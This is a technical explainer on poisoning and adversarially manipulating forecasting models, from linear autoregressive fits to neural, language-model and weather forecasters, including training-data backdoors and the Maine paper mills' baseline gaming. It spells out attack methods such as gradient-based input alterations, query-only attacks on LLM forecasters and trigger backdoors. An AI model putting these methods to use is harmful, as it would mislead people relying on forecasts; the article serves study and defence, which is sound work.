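This is a Hankel matrix, in which each rising diagonal repeats a single value. A false value for c affects three rows, as an input in two and as the value to predict in one. In an AR(p) model, a value well inside the series appears in p + 1 rows, while the first and last values each appear in only one.

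Suppose the week in the two-day example turns out exactly as Bob forecast, so the values from Monday to Saturday are 1, 2, 0.4, −1, −0.74 and 0.23. If he refits to these six values, he gets his weights of 0.5 and −0.6 back. If Alice reports 0.9 for Wednesday instead of 0.4, he gets different ones:

| Where the false figure enters the regression | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.500 | −0.600 |
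| Only as the value to predict | 0.681 | −0.611 |
| Only as an input | 0.409 | −0.585 |
| In all three rows, as it really does | 0.575 | −0.600 |

The false figure raises the first weight when it is a value to predict and lowers that weight when it is an input. Earlier methods for attacking linear regression let the attacker change only the inputs or only the values to predict, so they would give the wrong result here.

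By Saturday, Bob no longer uses Wednesday's figure as an input, but it still raises his forecast for Sunday from 0.559 to 0.577 because it has changed his weights.

### How Alice finds the best alteration

Alice wants Bob's fitted weights $\hat\theta$ to be as close as possible to a target model $\theta^\dagger$, such as one that predicts rising profits. She can change every value in the record, but the length of her alteration (the square root of the sum of squared changes) must not exceed a budget β. Her problem is

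$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\beta}\ \tfrac12\|\hat\theta(\delta)-\theta^\dagger\|^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|X_\delta\theta-y_\delta\|^2$$

Here $y_\delta$ contains the values to predict and $X_\delta$ contains the inputs, both built from the altered record. The problem is bilevel because Bob's minimisation is nested inside Alice's.

When the weights were fixed, Alice could use a quadratic program because the forecasts moved in proportion to her changes. The fitted weights don't. At the honest record, raising Wednesday's figure raises the first weight at a rate of 0.262 per unit, so an extra 0.5 should add 0.131. It actually adds 0.075. Alfeld and colleagues therefore use projected gradient descent, which works in small steps:

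1. Alice starts with a small random alteration and fits the model as Bob would.
2. She calculates how her loss (half the squared distance to the target) would respond to a slight change in each reported value.
3. She moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the alteration is now longer than β, she scales it back to that length. Then she refits and repeats.

The slopes in the second step come from the chain rule:

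$$\nabla_\delta = (\hat\theta-\theta^\dagger)^\top \cdot \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial[y\,|\,X]} \cdot \frac{\partial[y\,|\,X]}{\partial\delta}$$

The last factor is the derivative of the transformation. For the Hankel arrangement it is a matrix of zeros and ones that records where each value appears. The middle factor is the derivative of the learner. Least-squares weights satisfy $X^\top X\hat\theta = X^\top y$, and differentiating both sides gives

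$$d\hat\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}\left[X^\top(dy - dX\,\hat\theta) + dX^\top(y - X\hat\theta)\right]$$

The inverse matrix at the front is large in directions where the inputs vary little. Bob's data constrain those combinations of weights only weakly, so Alice can move them with small changes to the observed values.

The method is easy to adapt because it keeps the two derivatives separate. If Bob adds a constant to his model, Alice multiplies by one more derivative to account for the column of ones this adds to his inputs.

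### How far small alterations moved the weights

To test the attack, Alfeld and colleagues generated 100 series of 100 values from random stationary AR(7) models, with noise of standard deviation 1. For each series they drew 150 target models, 50 at each of three distances from the weights Bob would fit to unaltered data. The table gives Alice's mean loss after the attack. In the row for no attack, each loss is half the square of the distance.

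| Budget β | Target at 1.294 | Target at 1.399 | Target at 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

With the smallest budget, Alice can change each value by only 0.025 if she spreads the changes evenly. The paper reports that this budget lets her shift Bob's model by 0.911 on average when her target is 1.294 away, but that figure doesn't follow from the results. Alfeld and colleagues subtracted the loss of 0.393 from the distance (which gives 0.901), although they had defined the loss as half the square of the remaining distance. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a remaining distance of √(2 × 0.393) ≈ 0.89, so Alice moved the model about 0.41 closer to her target.

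They were also surprised that the loss rises much faster than the distance to the target. Between the nearest and furthest targets, the distance rises by 17% and the loss by 84%. Most of this is because the loss is squared. If Alice got 0.41 closer to the target in every case, the loss would rise from 0.393 for the nearest targets to 0.61 for the furthest, about two-thirds of the reported rise to 0.722.

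The effect of the budget is harder to explain. For the nearest targets, a budget of 0.25 removes 0.44 of the loss, and one eight times as large removes only another 0.10. An AR(1) behaves quite differently. By the formula for $d\hat\theta$, the most that a small budget can move its fitted weight is about

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\theta^2)\,\beta}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

where n is the length of the series and σ the standard deviation of its noise. For a weight of 0.5 and 100 values, this is 0.03 with a budget of 0.25 and 0.21 with a budget of 2, so the shift grows in proportion to the budget. An AR(7) fitted to 100 values may have some combinations of weights that move very easily and others that hardly move, in which case Alice would exhaust the easy ones first. The search may also have stopped too early, since it ended once the loss had changed by less than 0.001 over ten steps. Without measured losses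 for a budget of zero, it is hard to say how much of the large first drop is real.

The AR(1) formula also shows that a longer history protects Bob. If Alice's budget stays the same, four times as much data halves the shift.

Alice has a large advantage in the experiment because she knows the whole series and Bob's fitting method and can change any value. The experiment also measures only the distance between sets of weights. Two models far apart by this measure can make similar forecasts, so the results don't show how much money a buyer would lose.

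### What refitting does to lies and to nudges

Even if Alice is not trying to change Bob's weights, how refitting affects them depends on whether she has been misreporting the series or changing the series itself. The table shows the effect for an AR(1) environment with weight 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1, when Bob refits to a long stretch of manipulated data.

| Manipulation | Refitted weight |
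|---|---|
| Random misreports of +5 or −5 on 5% of days | 0.26 |
| Slowly drifting misreports (variance 1, correlation 0.95 from day to day) | 0.69 |
| Random nudges of +5 or −5 on 5% of days | 0.50 |
| A nudge every day of 1.304 − 0.391x | 0.11 |

Random misreports shrink the weight. Least squares divides the average product of neighbouring values by the average square. Random lies inflate the squares but on average leave the products alone. Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, give the result when each day has probability p of a misreport, equally likely to be +ζ or −ζ:

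$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta}{1 + p(1-\theta^2)\zeta^2}$$

They also point out that one large enough false value can push the estimate close to zero. In a series of 100 values, a false value of 10 would reduce the estimated weight from 0.5 to roughly 0.29. Alice might report that value to change one forecast and accidentally distort the weight Bob gets when he next refits the model.

Misreports that drift slowly have the opposite effect, raising the refitted weight. If the misreports are unrelated to the true series, the refitted weight is an average of the true weight and the correlation between neighbouring misreports, weighted by the variances of the true series and the misreports respectively. An owner who inflates her profits a little more each quarter therefore makes them look more persistent than they are.

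Random nudges do Bob no lasting harm, because each one affects later values according to the environment's own rule. After a nudge of 20, the series passes through values near 10, 5 and 2.5, which make the weight of 0.5 easier to estimate than ordinary data do. A very large nudge therefore moves Bob's estimate closer to 0.5, unlike a very large false reading, which pulls it towards zero.

This changes when the nudges depend on the state of the series, as they do under an LQR policy. In the two-nudge example, Alice's rule for the last nudge was 1.304 − 0.391x, and a greedy attacker would follow that rule every day. The environment adds 0.5x, so the next value averages

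$$0.5x + 1.304 - 0.391x = 1.304 + 0.109x$$

If Bob refits his model to the attacked series, he gets a constant of 1.304 and a weight of 0.109. The LQR rule for a long attack gives a weight of 0.104. The attacked series is an AR(1) with the original noise, so Bob's new model fits it perfectly, and no test on its residuals (the errors left after fitting) can reveal the attack.

At first, refitting works against Alice. Her nudges hold the series at about 1.46. With his old weight of 0.6, Bob predicted 0.88, fairly close to her target of 1. After refitting, he correctly predicts 1.46. To bring his forecast back to 1, she would have to push the series down to −2.8, because his new model's forecast depends very little on the latest value.

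Bob's new model becomes inaccurate when the attacker stops. The series then falls on average to 0.73, 0.37 and 0.18 over the next three days, while his one-day-ahead forecasts for those days are 1.46, 1.38 and 1.34. He keeps predicting about 1.3 after the series has returned to zero, until he refits the model to data from after the attack.

Alice could also choose her rule so that Bob learns a particular weight. If she adds 0.4 times the current value every day, Bob learns a weight of 0.9. This takes nudges with a standard deviation of 0.92, almost as large as the natural noise. A linear model is too simple to hide a backdoor, which is a special response to a trigger pattern. But a higher weight would make later attacks easier, because forecasts several days ahead would react more to the latest value. Neither Chen and Zhu nor Alfeld and colleagues tested this two-stage attack.

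### Poisoning the data behind a linear system

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate how a machine or a building responds to its controls. The model is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is now an input that the engineer chooses, such as heating power, and $w_t$ is noise. An autoregressive environment is the special case without an input, with the last p values as its state.

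Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studies an attacker who alters the recorded states and inputs before the engineer estimates A and B by least squares. Altering the record has the same effect on the estimate as adding this to the noise:

$$\Delta w_t = \Delta x_{t+1} - A\,\Delta x_t - B\,\Delta u_t$$

The estimation error grows with this extra noise and shrinks as the recorded data vary more. An attacker can therefore increase the error by making the records either noisier or less varied.

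In one of Russo's examples, the attacker leaves the states alone and replaces the log of random inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. The false log looks normal but is unrelated to what the system did, so the estimate of B, the effect of the inputs on the states, tends to zero as the data accumulate. An engineer can detect this by testing whether the logged inputs help explain the states. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic was about 233 for the original log and 0.15 for the false one.

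False states are detectable because each $\Delta x$ enters two successive equations, which tends to make the residuals larger and correlated from one step to the next. Russo's most careful attacker maximises the estimation error while letting the size of the residuals, their correlations over 25 lags and the test for the inputs change by no more than a set percentage. On a simulated system with four state variables and 500 steps, a limit of 5% still allowed an average error of about 2 in A, and the indicators showed nothing unusual. For comparison, the weights of two stationary AR(1) models always differ by less than 2.

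The attacker in this simulation knows the complete dataset and optimises 2,504 numbers at once. Few real attackers could do this, but someone who supplies the whole history, such as the owner selling her company, could come close.

### Fitting a model that tolerates lies

Statisticians studied false values in time series long before anyone studied them as attacks. They call a value that is wrong only in the record (a misreport) an additive outlier, and a shock that enters the series and affects later values (a nudge) an innovation outlier. *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2016) notes that statisticians have usually considered additive outliers the harder kind, which agrees with the effects of random misreports and random nudges.

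The usual measure of an estimator's resistance is its breakdown point, the largest share of false values it can tolerate before its estimate carries no information about the unaltered data. A high breakdown point is difficult to achieve with time series because each false value contaminates up to p + 1 rows of an AR(p) regression. If every eighth value is false, every row of an AR(7) regression contains a false value. That share, 12.5%, matches the breakdown point of 1/(p + 1) that *Robust estimation of stationary continuous-time ARMA models via indirect inference* (2018) gives for GM-estimators, which limit the influence of extreme inputs as well as extreme errors.

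Bob might instead calculate the weights from the correlations between earlier and later values, as in the Yule–Walker method. The standard estimates of those correlations have a breakdown point of zero. According to *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties* (2011), the highest possible breakdown point for any estimator of this kind is 25%.

For the weight of an AR(1), Genton and Lucas calculate a breakdown point of zero for least squares and 22.1% for least median of squares, which minimises the median squared error instead of the sum. Dividing each value by the one before it and taking the median of these ratios has a breakdown point of 50%. Both median methods reach 50% in ordinary regression, so a method's breakdown point there is a poor guide to its breakdown point on a time series. The AR(1) figures assume random errors of either sign, and an attacker may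 choose more harmful ones.

An estimate can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust estimation for ARMA models*, measured this by simulating 500 series of 200 values from an AR(1) model with weight 0.5 and adding a fixed amount to every tenth value. The table gives the typical error in the estimated weight, calculated as the square root of the paper's mean squared errors.

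| Method | No false values | Lies of 4 | Lies of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Removing detected outliers | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Muler and colleagues' robust method | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

One fitting method replaces a value that is far from its prediction with one closer to the prediction before computing later residuals, so that a single altered value distorts one residual instead of several. It also caps how much very large errors count. On unaltered data, it is almost as accurate as maximum likelihood. Removing detected outliers works less well, partly because several similar outliers can make one another harder to detect.

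The robust method makes a larger error with alterations of size 4 than with alterations of size 6, because it detects the larger ones more reliably. An attacker who expects a robust estimator would therefore do better with medium-sized alterations.

The choice of fitting method matters on real data too. Muler and colleagues fitted an AR(2) to yearly changes in a monthly count of telephone extensions, which contains a few extreme values not caused by an attacker. Maximum likelihood gave weights of 0.48 and −0.17, while their robust method gave 0.42 and 0.36, so the two methods disagreed on the sign of the second weight.

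### What the guarantees leave out

Bhatia and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to the true weights even when some of the values are false. It first clips extreme values, then alternates between estimating which blocks of rows are corrupted and refitting the weights to the corrected data. For an AR(p) model fitted to n values, the number of false values may be at most of the order n/(p log n). With 1,000 values and an AR(7), that is about 2% of the series, multiplied by an unspecified constant that depends on the process. The permitted share shrinks as the series gets longer.

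A newer result covers systems with several variables. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, estimate the matrix A together with the false observations, using the fact that each false observation spoils two successive equations. Up to logarithmic factors, their error bound is of the order

$$\sqrt{k/T} + \sqrt{ns/T}$$

for T observations of n variables, of which s observations are false, when A has k non-zero entries. If the same share of observations is always false, the second term doesn't shrink as more data arrive, so the bound no longer promises convergence to the truth. The result doesn't transfer directly to an AR(p) written as a system, because one false value would then appear in p successive states.

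Both results allow almost any false values, but they require the attacker to choose which days to falsify without looking at the data. Alice has no reason to do that and would pick the days when a false value does the most damage. Russo cites the view that no estimator is likely to converge to the truth against a fully adaptive attacker. The guarantees also hold only if most values are unaltered. The attackers in Russo's paper and in the 2019 experiment can change every value slightly, so looking for a few large outliers does little against them.

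The guarantees for nudges depend on how often Alice acts. If the environment has no noise and she acts on fewer than half the days, most days follow the true equation exactly. Bob can then find it by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) shows that this recovers the system exactly, whatever the nudges, if the probability of an attack at each step is below 0.5. Recovery is harder when Bob observes only part of the state. The guarantee in *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) requires an attack probability below 1/(4k − 2), where k grows with the number of past inputs in the model, so the limit is under 6% for k = 5. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) raises the limit to 0.5 for attacks that enter through a known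 set of channels.

Real series also contain noise, which makes exact recovery impossible. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, prove that no single convex fitting criterion, whether it uses squared errors, absolute errors or a mixture, is sure to converge to the truth under both noise and attacks. In their two-step method, Bob first minimises absolute errors to find the attacked days, then drops those days and fits the rest by least squares. This works well when the nudges are much larger than the noise, but small nudges are hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

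None of these guarantees applies to Chen and Zhu's attacker, because she acts at every step. When she sets her nudge to 1.304 − 0.391x, every day's data fit a weight of 0.109, so a robust estimator finds no outliers to discard. Bob could learn the environment's own weight of 0.5 only if he knew her nudges or had data from a period in which she made none.

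## Are neural and language-model forecasters open to the same manipulation?

A neural forecaster also predicts from a series' recent values, so altering those values changes its predictions. But Alice's exact formulas no longer apply, because a network has no fixed multipliers. In Bob's AR(2), raising Tuesday's value by one unit always raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.5. In a network, the same change may have a large effect one week and almost none the next, and doubling the change may not double the effect.

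### How to attack without a formula

An attacker who has the network's weights can still calculate how much a forecast changes when each input changes slightly. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses these slopes once to move every input by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction helps. If Alice can change each value only up to a cap, this single step pushes one of Bob's linear forecasts as far as possible. In a network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one, as the 2019 attack on fitted weights does.

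An attacker without the network's weights can estimate the slopes by slightly changing one input at a time and measuring how far the forecast moves. With 96 inputs, each step of the attack requires 97 forecasts, so practical attacks often try random changes and keep those that help.

The attacker still doesn't know the future. This doesn't matter if she wants a particular forecast, but if she only wants the forecast to be wrong, she needs something to measure the error against. Many attacks use the network's own forecast from unaltered data in place of the actual future values. She also can't change what Bob has already recorded, which rules out many published attacks.

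### Why alterations have to agree from one forecast to the next

Suppose Alice wants to raise each of Bob's next-day forecasts and can alter each value by at most 0.1. On Tuesday evening, his forecast is 0.5 × Tuesday's value − 0.6 × Monday's value, so she should report Tuesday's value 0.1 too high and Monday's 0.1 too low, which raises the forecast by 0.11. On Wednesday evening, his forecast is 0.5 × Wednesday's value − 0.6 × Tuesday's value, so she now needs Tuesday's value to be 0.1 too low, but Bob already has the one she reported 0.1 too high.

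*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) points out a flaw in earlier attacks on neural forecasters, which optimise each input window separately. If a network reads the last 96 values, each value appears in up to 96 windows and may be altered differently in each one. A real attacker would have to keep rewriting the record, which Bob could notice by comparing today's copy with yesterday's. The 2016 attack avoids this problem because it targets forecasts made on a single date, and nudges avoid it because they change the real series.

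Su and colleagues therefore allow only one alteration per value, the same in every window and no larger than 10% of the value. Their method calculates the slopes in each window, adds up those for the same value, and moves the value in the direction of the total. It does this ten times, moving the value by 1% each time and carrying over part of the direction from earlier rounds.

In Bob's case, the slope for Tuesday's value is 0.5 in one window and −0.6 in the next. These add up to −0.1, so Alice should report Tuesday's value too low, and the same is true of every other day. If she reports every value 0.1 too low, each forecast rises by 0.01. That is an eleventh of the rise she could apparently get by altering each window separately, but over a long attack, no plan that uses the same altered values in every window raises the forecasts more on average.

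Su and colleagues tested the method on public data about electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. They attacked four networks of different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer), each of which predicted 96 steps from the previous 96. They compared the method with eight earlier attacks, which they made consistent by randomly choosing one of the contradictory alterations to each value. The table gives the average rise in squared error.

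| | Transformers | Consumption | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, weights known | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |
| Best earlier attack, weights known | 6.4% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| New method, computed on a different network | 6.5% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Best earlier attack, computed on a different network | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The comparison favors the new method because opposing alterations tend to cancel out when chosen at random. In Bob's case, random choices would leave his forecasts unchanged on average. The 25.7% figure also depends heavily on iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the errors of the other three networks rose by 15–24%.

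Su and colleagues attacked TimesNet on the traffic data with and without the consistency requirement. Gradient attacks that could alter each window separately raised TimesNet's error by 60–105%. The new method, which must alter each value the same way in every window, raised it by 15.5%, so consistency removed roughly three-quarters or more of the damage. This is one network on one dataset, but it suggests that results from window-by-window attacks can overstate the danger several times over.

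Even 15.5% is probably more than a real attacker could achieve. The method chooses how to alter each value using every window that contains it and the values that followed. The last of these windows begins with the value itself, so the calculation uses data from up to 191 steps later. An attacker who has to report each value as it arrives would not have that data. These attacks also reduce accuracy without steering forecasts towards a target.

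### Choosing when to attack

*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) considers a real-time attack on a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker knows the network's weights but sees only a recent stretch of data. A separate calculation gives a prediction interval, the range in which the next value will probably fall. The attacker alters the input when this interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones, which amounts to fewer than 10% of time steps.

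The data came from one household and from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, and the alterations could reach 5%, 10% or 15% of the data's range. The selective attack produced up to 2.42 times the error of an attack that altered a similar share of steps without choosing them. This ratio compares two attacks and does not measure the increase over the network's normal error. Tokgoz and colleagues count errors only at the steps under attack.

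A wide interval normally means that the network is uncertain, but they describe it as a sign of confidence, even though they note that intervals widen in volatile periods. The attacker is therefore choosing moments when demand is hard to predict and the network would probably make large errors anyway. The results on the Austin data fit this explanation. Tripling the budget of the fast gradient sign method increased the error at the chosen steps only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error for the unselective attack rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07, so the gap between the two attacks may have existed before the attacker changed any values.

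The selective attack was at least harder to detect. The detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was lower in every setting. When the fast gradient sign method was used to make the smallest alterations to the single household's data, the score fell from 0.369 to 0.165.

### Attacks that only need to see forecasts

Language models can forecast a time series by continuing it as text, with the values written out in digits. LLMTime does this with general-purpose language models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked LLMTime running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral. They also attacked Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to time series, and TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on time series.

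The attacker can only request forecasts. Her target is white noise with the same mean and spread as the input, so she is trying to remove any pattern from the 48-step forecast. She adds a small random signal to the input and checks whether the forecast moves closer to this target. She uses the result to estimate whether to raise or lower each of the 96 input values, and changes each by no more than 2% of the dataset's mean.

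The table shows how much the squared error rose in some of the tests. The figures in brackets are for random noise of the same size.

| Forecaster | Transformer data (ETTh1) | Istanbul traffic | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 17% (7%) | 76% (10%) | 70% (15%) |
| TimeGPT | 2% (0%) | 1% (−2%) | 126% (29%) |
| iTransformer | 6% (1%) | 1% (2%) | 44% (29%) |
| TimesNet | 11% (1%) | 5% (1%) | 11% (16%) |

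Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than conventional networks such as iTransformer and TimesNet. Their results support this for LLMTime with GPT-4, but TimeGPT's error rose no more than that of the conventional networks on the transformer and traffic data. The conventional networks also had the advantage of training on each full dataset, which LLMTime and TimeGPT had not seen before. The language models tested are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

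A limit of 2% still allows large changes to exchange rates, which usually move by less than 1% in a day. This may be why random noise alone raised the forecast errors for exchange rates by 15–29%.

*TSFAdv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another attack that works from forecasts alone. The attack measures how strongly a network reacts to alterations at different frequencies and uses the results to guide its random trials. The tests covered seven network designs and allowed 200 requests for forecasts. The median gains, presumably over earlier attacks, were 38.78% in a measure of how far the forecast's shape changed and 26.47% in a measure of errors in its slope. Both measure distortion, so they don't show whether an attacker could produce a specific forecast.

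### Forcing a chosen forecast

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, did try to obtain chosen forecasts. Their victims were six foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They built each target from the forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$ that the model made from unaltered data:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$$

Multiplying the original forecast by a negative a turns it upside down, and a positive a stretches or shrinks it. With a = 1, adding a term c that grows steadily makes the forecast drift away from the original, while a c that is non-zero on only a few days changes the forecast for just those days. Some of the attackers know the model's weights, and others can only request forecasts. They can alter only a limited number of values, each by a limited amount. By default they change only the latest values,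 because these affected the forecast most, as they often do in an autoregressive model.

Small alterations could reverse trends, add drift and change the size of swings in the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sparse network structure or pretraining on several tasks may make a model harder to manipulate. The largest permitted alteration is a multiple of the series' variance instead of its standard deviation, so its size relative to the data can depend on the units. Unless the data are standardised first, switching from kilowatts to watts would multiply the values by a thousand but the permitted alteration by a million.

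Reversing the sign of a linear forecast takes a large alteration. To make Bob predict −0.4, 1 and 0.74 instead of 0.4, −1 and −0.74, Alice has to reverse the sign of both his inputs by lowering Monday's value by 2 and Tuesday's by 4. If a small alteration can do the same to a foundation model, that model is more vulnerable than Bob's in this respect.

The attack in *Fre-CW* (2025) also pushes neural forecasts towards a chosen series, by matching the target's frequencies as well as its values.

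*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack that made Google's weather model GenCast predict extreme events that were not going to happen. GenCast is autoregressive, much like Bob's AR(2). It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the last two and uses that prediction as an input, but each state is a grid of temperatures, winds and other measurements covering the whole planet. GenCast produces each prediction by starting from random noise and refining it over many steps. Calculating slopes through all these steps is infeasible, so the attack approximates the process with fewer.

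The attacker knows the model's weights, a reasonable assumption because developers generally publish the leading AI weather models. Her alterations average zero for each kind of measurement and stay within that measurement's normal uncertainty. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, she could create a false forecast of high winds, heavy rain or extreme heat at a place of her choice. She could also hide real events. In one test, the altered forecast showed Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, attempts to detect the alterations succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

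Imgrund and colleagues compare this amount of data to the contribution of a single satellite, but their attacker changes the finished grid. Weather services build that grid by combining readings from many sources with an earlier forecast. Someone who controlled one satellite would be altering its readings before this step, and the other data could weaken the changes.

*Forecasting Fails* (2025) also finds AI weather models highly vulnerable to changes in the initial weather fields, and warns that an attacker could create, erase or mistime events in the forecast. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to look for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere that would alter the rain forecast, avoiding changes that only exploit quirks of the model. Such changes are closer to nudging the weather itself than to reporting it falsely.

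### Are linear forecasters any safer?

These experiments don't settle whether a neural network is easier to manipulate than a linear model, because Su, Tokgoz, Liu, Zhang and their colleagues all left linear models out of their tests. Liu and colleagues mention earlier white-box attacks on ARIMA but compare only different kinds of network.

One clear advantage of a linear forecaster is that its user can calculate the worst case. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, she can move a forecast by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its multipliers. For Bob's three forecasts, the limits are 1.1ε, 0.65ε and 0.685ε. For the forecaster of US growth with weights of 0.33 and 0.13, the limit for the next quarter is 0.46ε. With a neural network, the failure of one attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail.

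An attacker can still cause a large error in a linear model's forecast in the worst case. Suppose a model uses 96 past values, with weights that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1. Although the weights sum to zero, their absolute values sum to 9.6, so an attacker who could change each past value by only 0.1 could move a single forecast by almost 1. A fair comparison would give the linear model and the neural network the same data, the same cap on the size of alterations and the same requirement that alterations stay consistent over time.

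### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a network during training. She adds examples to the training data in which a small pattern, the trigger, is followed by the forecast she wants. The trained network predicts normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produces her forecast. She can't hide a backdoor in Bob's AR(2), because any change to its two weights also changes its ordinary forecasts, but she can hide one in a linear model with many inputs if the model puts weight on a pattern that hardly ever occurs in unaltered data.

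*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can change the training data but knows nothing about the network trained on it. She adds a trigger to a stretch of past values and her chosen pattern to later ones, with a separate delay for each variable. For example, a trigger in the traffic data at 6 p.m. could make the network predict a jam on the main road an hour later and jams on other roads at different times.

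Overlapping windows complicate this attack too, because many training windows contain only part of the trigger or part of the pattern. When optimising the trigger, the method excludes windows that contain only part of the trigger and gives more weight to those that show more of the pattern. On five real datasets, the attack placed the pattern more accurately than earlier backdoors, with similar or smaller errors elsewhere in the forecast.

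Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *BadTime* that this attack covers forecasts of at most 12 steps. Their own attack reaches 720 steps and still works with only 1% of the training data poisoned, but the attacker has to run the training, for instance as a company that trains models for others.

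## Can electricity forecasts be manipulated in practice?

Alfeld and colleagues imagined a paper mill that changes its electricity use to mislead a forecaster. Two paper mills in Maine had done something similar nine years before that work was published. For five days in July 2007, they bought extra power, which raised the grid operator's estimate of their normal use. For the next six months, they collected payments based on that estimate.

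The estimate was of each mill's own electricity use, not the region's demand. A mill controls all of its own series but only a tiny part of the regional one, so the estimate was far easier to manipulate than the target in the 2016 paper.

### How the mills were paid for saving nothing

Grid operators pay some large customers to use less power when it is scarce or expensive, an arrangement called demand response. The operator cannot measure how much power a customer would otherwise have used, so it predicts this amount, the baseline, from the customer's recent use. It then pays the customer for the difference between the baseline and the meter reading.

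In 2007 the region's operator, ISO New England, ran a programme in which customers offered to cut their electricity use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. the next day. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices wholesale electricity markets, describes the baseline rule in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against one of the mills, Lincoln Paper and Tissue. The operator started with a customer's average use in each hour over its first five business days. After that, it updated the baseline each day to a weighted average of the old baseline and the day's metered use, skipping any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer.

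Lincoln normally took about 16 MW from the grid and generated the rest of its power. During its five baseline days, it turned a generator down by about 3 MW in the programme's hours and bought the difference, so its grid use rose to about 19 MW. It then ran the generator normally again and offered a reduction almost every weekday at the lowest price allowed, $50 per MWh. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted nearly every offer. Lincoln appeared to cut its grid use by about 3 MW on those days, although it was only running as usual.

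The Rumford Paper Company did the same on a larger scale. According to the facts it agreed to in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), its grid use was 30–45 MW during the baseline hours and dropped to 5–10 MW just after 6 p.m., although its actual consumption hardly varied between day and night.

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in own generation | about 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
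| Cost of five days' extra power | about $10,000 | $120,000 (expected) |
| Payments for the false savings | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
| The mill's share of those payments | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |

Lincoln received about 38 times what it spent, and Rumford about 24 times. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Rumford's consultant, Competitive Energy Services, lists a payment of $36,193 for Rumford's first day. At that rate, the mill's share would have covered the cost of the extra power in four days.

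These figures also show what it cost the mills to change the observed values. Lincoln bought roughly 165 MWh of extra power over 55 hours, at about $60 per MWh. Rumford bought 1,650–2,200 MWh, at $55–73 per MWh. Rumford's purchase was more than ten times as large but cost about the same per MWh, so for these mills a cost proportional to the size of the change fits better than the quadratic cost in the 2016 paper.

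### Why the false baseline lasted six months

Let $B_t$ be the baseline after day t, $x_t$ the metered use that day, and w the weight on the old baseline. For any one hour of the day, the operator's rule was

$$B_t = \begin{cases} wB_{t-1} + (1-w)x_t & \text{on days without an accepted offer} \\ B_{t-1} & \text{on days with an accepted offer} \end{cases}$$

If no offers are accepted, repeated substitution turns the top line into

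$$B_t = (1-w)\left(x_t + wx_{t-1} + w^2x_{t-2} + \dots\right)$$

plus a shrinking contribution from the first five days. The baseline is therefore a weighted sum of past values, like an autoregressive forecast, but with a long memory and with weights that the operator fixed in advance instead of estimating.

Lincoln's figures suggest that w was around 0.9. Its baseline fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW over nine updates. If its grid use on those days was 16 MW, each update kept about 93% of the gap between the baseline and actual use, or 90% if its use was 16.7 MW.

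With w = 0.9, normal use of 16 MW and a false starting baseline of 19 MW, the rule gives:

| Weekday after the baseline period | Baseline if every day counts | Baseline if the operator accepts every offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| 6 | 17.77 | 19.00 |
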